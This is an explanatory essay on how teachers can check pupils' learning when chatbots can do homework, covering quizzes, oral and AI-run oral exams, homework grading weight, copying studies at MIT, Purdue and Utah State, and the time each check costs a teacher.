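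Some teachers would rather set homework too hard for a chatbot. Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, gave GPT-4 questions from 50 courses at a Swiss technical university, and it answered 65.8% correctly. It did worse on harder questions, but so did the students, and the researchers called harder assessments "only a half-solution". Chatbots have improved so much since then that setting harder homework now helps little.

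### What each check can show

Suppose a class does the ticket problem and a few like it for homework on Monday. On Friday the teacher gives them ten minutes to solve a new one on paper. A café sells 40 drinks, tea at $2 and coffee at $3, and takes $95. How many of each did it sell? A pupil who writes the two equations and finds 25 teas and 15 coffees has learned what the homework was meant to teach, however she did the homework.

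A wrong answer is harder to interpret. Suppose 20 pupils in a class of 30 understand the topic and get such a question right nine times out of ten, while the other ten get it right two times out of ten. About ten pupils will get it wrong, including about two who understand the topic. Several weeks of quizzes are a much more reliable guide to each pupil's understanding than a single quiz.

A failed quiz doesn't prove that the pupil copied. *The benefits of completing homework for students with different aptitudes* (2013) found that weaker students in a university physics course gained nothing from doing more of their homework, and copying didn't seem to be the reason. The homework may have been too hard for them to learn from.

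Writing in class shows whether a pupil can plan an argument and put it into words within a lesson, though it favours pupils who write quickly.

Making pupils write their homework by hand is not a substitute for testing them without AI. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) compared homework with supervised exams in maths courses at a university in China. Homework averages ranged from 91 to nearly 100, and final exam averages from 49 to 79. Handwritten homework predicted exam results no better than online homework, probably because students can copy out a chatbot's working. The study has no classes from before ChatGPT, so some of the gap may be the ordinary difference between homework and a hard exam.

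Oral questions let the teacher follow up. If a pupil says that the second equation is about money, the teacher can ask how it would change if coffee cost $4. Ipeirotis and Rizakos began using oral exams at New York University after noticing that many students who had submitted good project analyses couldn't explain a single decision in them (*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, 2026). But the result depends partly on the examiner and on the pupil's nerves. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), which reviews earlier work on oral exams in computing, notes that examiners are consistent only if they follow a script.

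A quicker check is for the teacher to circle one line of the pupil's homework and ask her to explain, aloud or in two written sentences, why a number such as 580 belongs there. This catches a pupil who pasted an answer without reading it. A correct explanation doesn't show that the pupil could have written the line herself, because following a worked solution is easier than finding one.

Giving homework little or no weight in the grade makes copying less rewarding, though it doesn't test anything. Pupils also copy to save time or to avoid trouble at home, so ISTE+ASCD's *What If We Stopped Grading Homework?* (2026) goes too far in arguing that taking homework out of the grade eliminates the incentive to copy.

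Teachers may still be able to tell from ungraded work roughly how the whole class is doing. *Investigating students' behavior and performance in online conceptual assessment* (2019) found that about 10% of students in introductory physics courses looked up answers on unsupervised online tests, and that excluding those students lowered the class average by only about 1%. The share who look up answers would probably be higher now that chatbots can answer the questions.

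### When copying stops paying

Suppose copying raises a pupil's homework mark from 80 to 100, but the practice she misses lowers her marks on supervised tests by ten points. If the tests make up the rest of her grade, copying raises it by five points when homework counts for half, and lowers it by seven when homework counts for 10%. With these numbers, copying lowers her grade whenever homework counts for less than a third.

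Testing a pupil without AI changes her behaviour only if she knows about the tests early enough, believes that copying will hurt her results, and cares about the grade. A pupil who only wants to pass may accept losing seven points to have a free evening.

### Copying before chatbots

Before ChatGPT, Palazzo, Lee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied homework copying using records from an online physics homework system (*Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying*, 2010). They counted a problem as copied if the time between opening it and entering all the answers was too short for an average student to read the problem and type the answers.

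Students copied about 11% of problems. Those who copied more than 30% were about three times as likely to fail the course as the others, despite starting with similar ability in maths and physics. According to MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds*, copying algebra problems was associated with scores two letter grades lower on similar problems in the final exam, but with no difference on conceptual questions. If the copiers had simply been lazier, they should have done worse on both, so missed practice probably explains much of the gap.

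These students copied even though they knew they would sit supervised exams. Copying was three times as common after the midterm exams as in the first three weeks. Two nights before a deadline, students who copied little had done about half the assignment, while heavy copiers had done about 15%. Palazzo and colleagues concluded that the immediate cause was time pressure on students who started late. An exam at the end of term does little for a student who still has nothing written the night before a deadline.

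Over three years, MIT cut copying to less than 3% of problems. The biggest fall came when a mechanics course replaced lectures with classes that gave students much more contact with staff. Copying halved again in a later course when the software made it harder and letter grades replaced a simple pass. The grading change fits the idea that students copy less when their final result depends more on what they know. But the software changed at the same time, and MIT didn't assign students to the old and new courses at random.

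Homework marks were already unreliable in other settings before AI chatbots. *A New Item Response Theory Model for Open-Ended Online Homework* (2015) estimated that students copied about 12% of their first attempts, regardless of ability, and that a few copied half.

### University courses that test students without AI

Supervised exams also failed to stop students at Purdue University in Indiana from using AI on their homework. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, studied a programming course with 13 homework assignments and three in-person written exams. Staff used software to flag suspicious work, then reviewed how each student's code had developed. They concluded that 267 of 584 students (45.7%) had used AI on at least one assignment.

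Those students averaged 61.9% on the exams, compared with 73.5% for the rest. Students with one suspicious assignment averaged 69.4%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%. Weaker students may have relied on AI more, so the gap doesn't prove that AI caused their lower marks. The gap was widest on the second midterm, so the first doesn't seem to have been enough of a warning. Racovan and colleagues don't say how much the exams counted towards the grade, which could affect how well exams deter copying.

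*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory programming course at Utah State University in which 96 students could use any AI tool for homework. After each weekly assignment, each student had to explain their code in a 15-minute interview with a teaching assistant or the instructor. The interview was worth 70% of the assignment mark.

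Students pasted in more of their code than the previous year's class, which had not been allowed to use AI, but spent about as long on the assignments. They took the same two supervised exams as the classes of the two previous years, and their scores were not significantly different. In a survey, 90% said the interviews motivated them to understand their code better.

Chung (2026), in *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era*, used quizzes instead. At Lawrence Technological University in Michigan, he allowed AI for programming assignments and cut most of them from 5% of the grade to 2%. Soon after each deadline, students took a closed-book quiz worth 5%, with instructions such as "Explain lines 40-50". Students who reported using more AI did no worse on the quizzes. But only 14 students took the course, too few to distinguish anything but a strong relationship from chance.

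Utah State's students were also taught in a new way, with recorded lectures to watch at home, and neither course had a control group. None of these studies randomly assigned classes to a check, and all of them involve adults at university, so they can't show how a thirteen-year-old would respond. The closest evidence from schools is the Tennessee trial of the three-in-a-row rule, which suggests that pupils may need good help after a check for it to improve their learning.

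University teachers are nevertheless moving towards testing students without AI. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, examined more than 36,000 syllabuses at the University of Michigan. Unsupervised work that students could do with AI has made up a shrinking share of grades since the pandemic, though the share is still larger than before it. The researchers found no reliable rise in grades in the courses that relied most on such work, and suggest that this shift may be part of the reason. Chirikov's study of another university did find a rise, but Zumel Dumlao and colleagues say that most of the differences between their estimates and his could be due to chance.

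### What the checks cost a teacher

A teacher with 150 pupils in five classes of 30 would need 12.5 hours to ask each pupil five minutes of oral questions about a single assignment. A ten-minute quiz would take 50 minutes to give, because each class sits it together. The table's assumed marking times are one minute for each quiz, half a minute for each written explanation and five minutes for each essay.

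| Check on one assignment | Lesson or interview time | Marking time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute quiz | 50 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Chosen step, explained in writing for three minutes | 15 minutes | 1.25 hours |
| Chosen step, explained aloud for one minute each | 2.5 hours | None |
| Essay written in one 50-minute lesson | About 4 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Five minutes of oral questions for every pupil | 12.5 hours | None |
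| Five minutes of oral questions for five pupils per class | About 2 hours | None |

Questioning every pupil orally on 20 assignments would take a teacher 250 hours, compared with 150 hours for talking to pupils whose work a detector had flagged. Quizzes would take about 50 hours to mark, and she could recover some of that time by no longer grading homework. Questioning five randomly chosen pupils per class on each assignment is a reasonable compromise. Each pupil would then have a one-in-six chance of being questioned on any assignment, and about 97% would be questioned at least once in the year.

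Utah State could interview all 96 students in a course because it had 11 trained teaching assistants. The interviews took 24 hours a week, and the instructor gave up one class in three to make time for them. Few schools have such assistants, and a school can't send a class of thirteen-year-olds home for a third of their lessons.

A weekly ten-minute quiz takes 4% of class time if a class has five 50-minute lessons a week. Some of that time still helps pupils learn, because trying to recall something usually helps people remember it. The teacher also has to write the questions, often without much guidance. Altavena (2026), in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help*, found that most American states have issued AI guidance for schools, but few include concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating.

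An AI examiner could make oral questioning cheaper. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had a voice program interview a class of 36 students for an average of 22 minutes each and a class of 37 for an average of 30. Three AI models graded the transcripts. One human examiner would have needed about 13 hours to interview the first class and 19 for the second. Ipeirotis and Rizakos suggest budgeting about 11 cents per student-minute. At that rate, questioning 150 pupils for five minutes each would cost about $80.

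The program had faults that would matter more with children. In the first class, 31% of its questioning turns contained several questions, and it interrupted students who paused to think. Students could take the exam wherever they liked, so they had to record themselves on a webcam to deter outside help. A school could avoid the webcam by running the interviews in a supervised room, but it would still have to decide whether to send recordings of children's voices to an outside company.

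### Young children, long essays and nervous pupils

Checks change behaviour least among young children. A seven-year-old won't practise on Monday because of a quiz on Friday, and her grades may mean little to her. Her teacher can still learn what she knows by watching her work, as primary teachers already do, but that won't replace any practice she has missed. Restriction or a parent's supervision therefore makes more sense at that age. Even for a thirteen-year-old, a quiz the next morning is likely to work better than one at the end of the week.

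Long essays and projects are the hardest work to check, because pupils can't redo three weeks of research in a lesson. A teacher can split the task into stages. Pupils might read at home with any tool they like, write a first draft in class over two lessons, and revise it at home. The teacher then compares the two versions and asks about the changes, such as why a pupil dropped a paragraph about the witches from an essay on Macbeth. This uses two or three lessons, so a teacher could do it a few times a year at most. She would also learn little about how well pupils can carry out a long project entirely alone.

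Being questioned face to face frightens some pupils. In the New York classes, 83% of survey respondents in the first group and 63% in the second found the AI's oral exam more stressful than a written one, though about two-thirds of each group agreed that it tested what they actually understood. Some students who had special arrangements for anxiety found the AI examiner less stressful than their usual exams. One international student struggled to explain ideas in English under pressure, a difficulty many pupils learning the language of instruction would recognise. At Utah State, about a third of the students who commented on what they disliked said some assistants marked more harshly or asked harder questions than others.

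*Scalable Conversational Assessment* reports that in one set of large courses, stress fell after students' first oral exam. A school could start with questions that don't count toward the grade and let anxious pupils answer in writing. Extra time is harder to arrange. The instructors in *The Conversational Exam* (2026) examined students in groups and tried to give extra time discreetly, but one student preferred to have it openly. They then had to agree with each student concerned on using a visible timer.

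Tests always reveal missed practice after some delay. The copying at MIT grew during the term, so a first quiz in the second week is more useful than a thorough exam in the tenth. The quiz also has to cover what pupils will eventually need. In one term of Wang and colleagues' linear algebra classes, averages were between 82 and 87 on the midterm but about 50 on a final exam that emphasised concepts. A weekly quiz on routine calculation could be as falsely reassuring as that midterm.

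### What the teacher knows under a ban

Suppose a teacher whose school bans AI for homework collects thirty perfect sheets on equations. She can't tell which pupils solved the problems themselves, and an AI detector won't settle it. At another school, where pupils may use any chatbot, a teacher gives the café quiz and finds that eleven pupils have put 40 where the 95 belongs. She knows much more than the first teacher about what her pupils can do, though less about how they did their homework.

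The Utah State course allows a rough comparison of this kind. Pasted text made up 61% of the characters students entered in their assignments in the year the course banned AI, and 68% in the year it allowed AI. Some of that text may have come from sources other than AI, but even under the ban the instructor clearly couldn't assume that students had written their own code. The supervised exams did show what students could do, and the scores hardly differed between the two years. The ALEKS records are consistent with this, since students' unusual speed on word problems disappeared when someone was watching.

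One advantage of a ban that pupils obey is that teachers can trust long pieces of work that no quiz can replace. But to know whether pupils are obeying it, teachers would need to ask them about that work or watch them write. So a school with a ban needs to test pupils without AI as much as a school without one, and can use the same quizzes. A school could also get some idea of whether its ban makes pupils practise more by giving the same quizzes for a term to two similar classes, one with a ban on AI for homework and one without.
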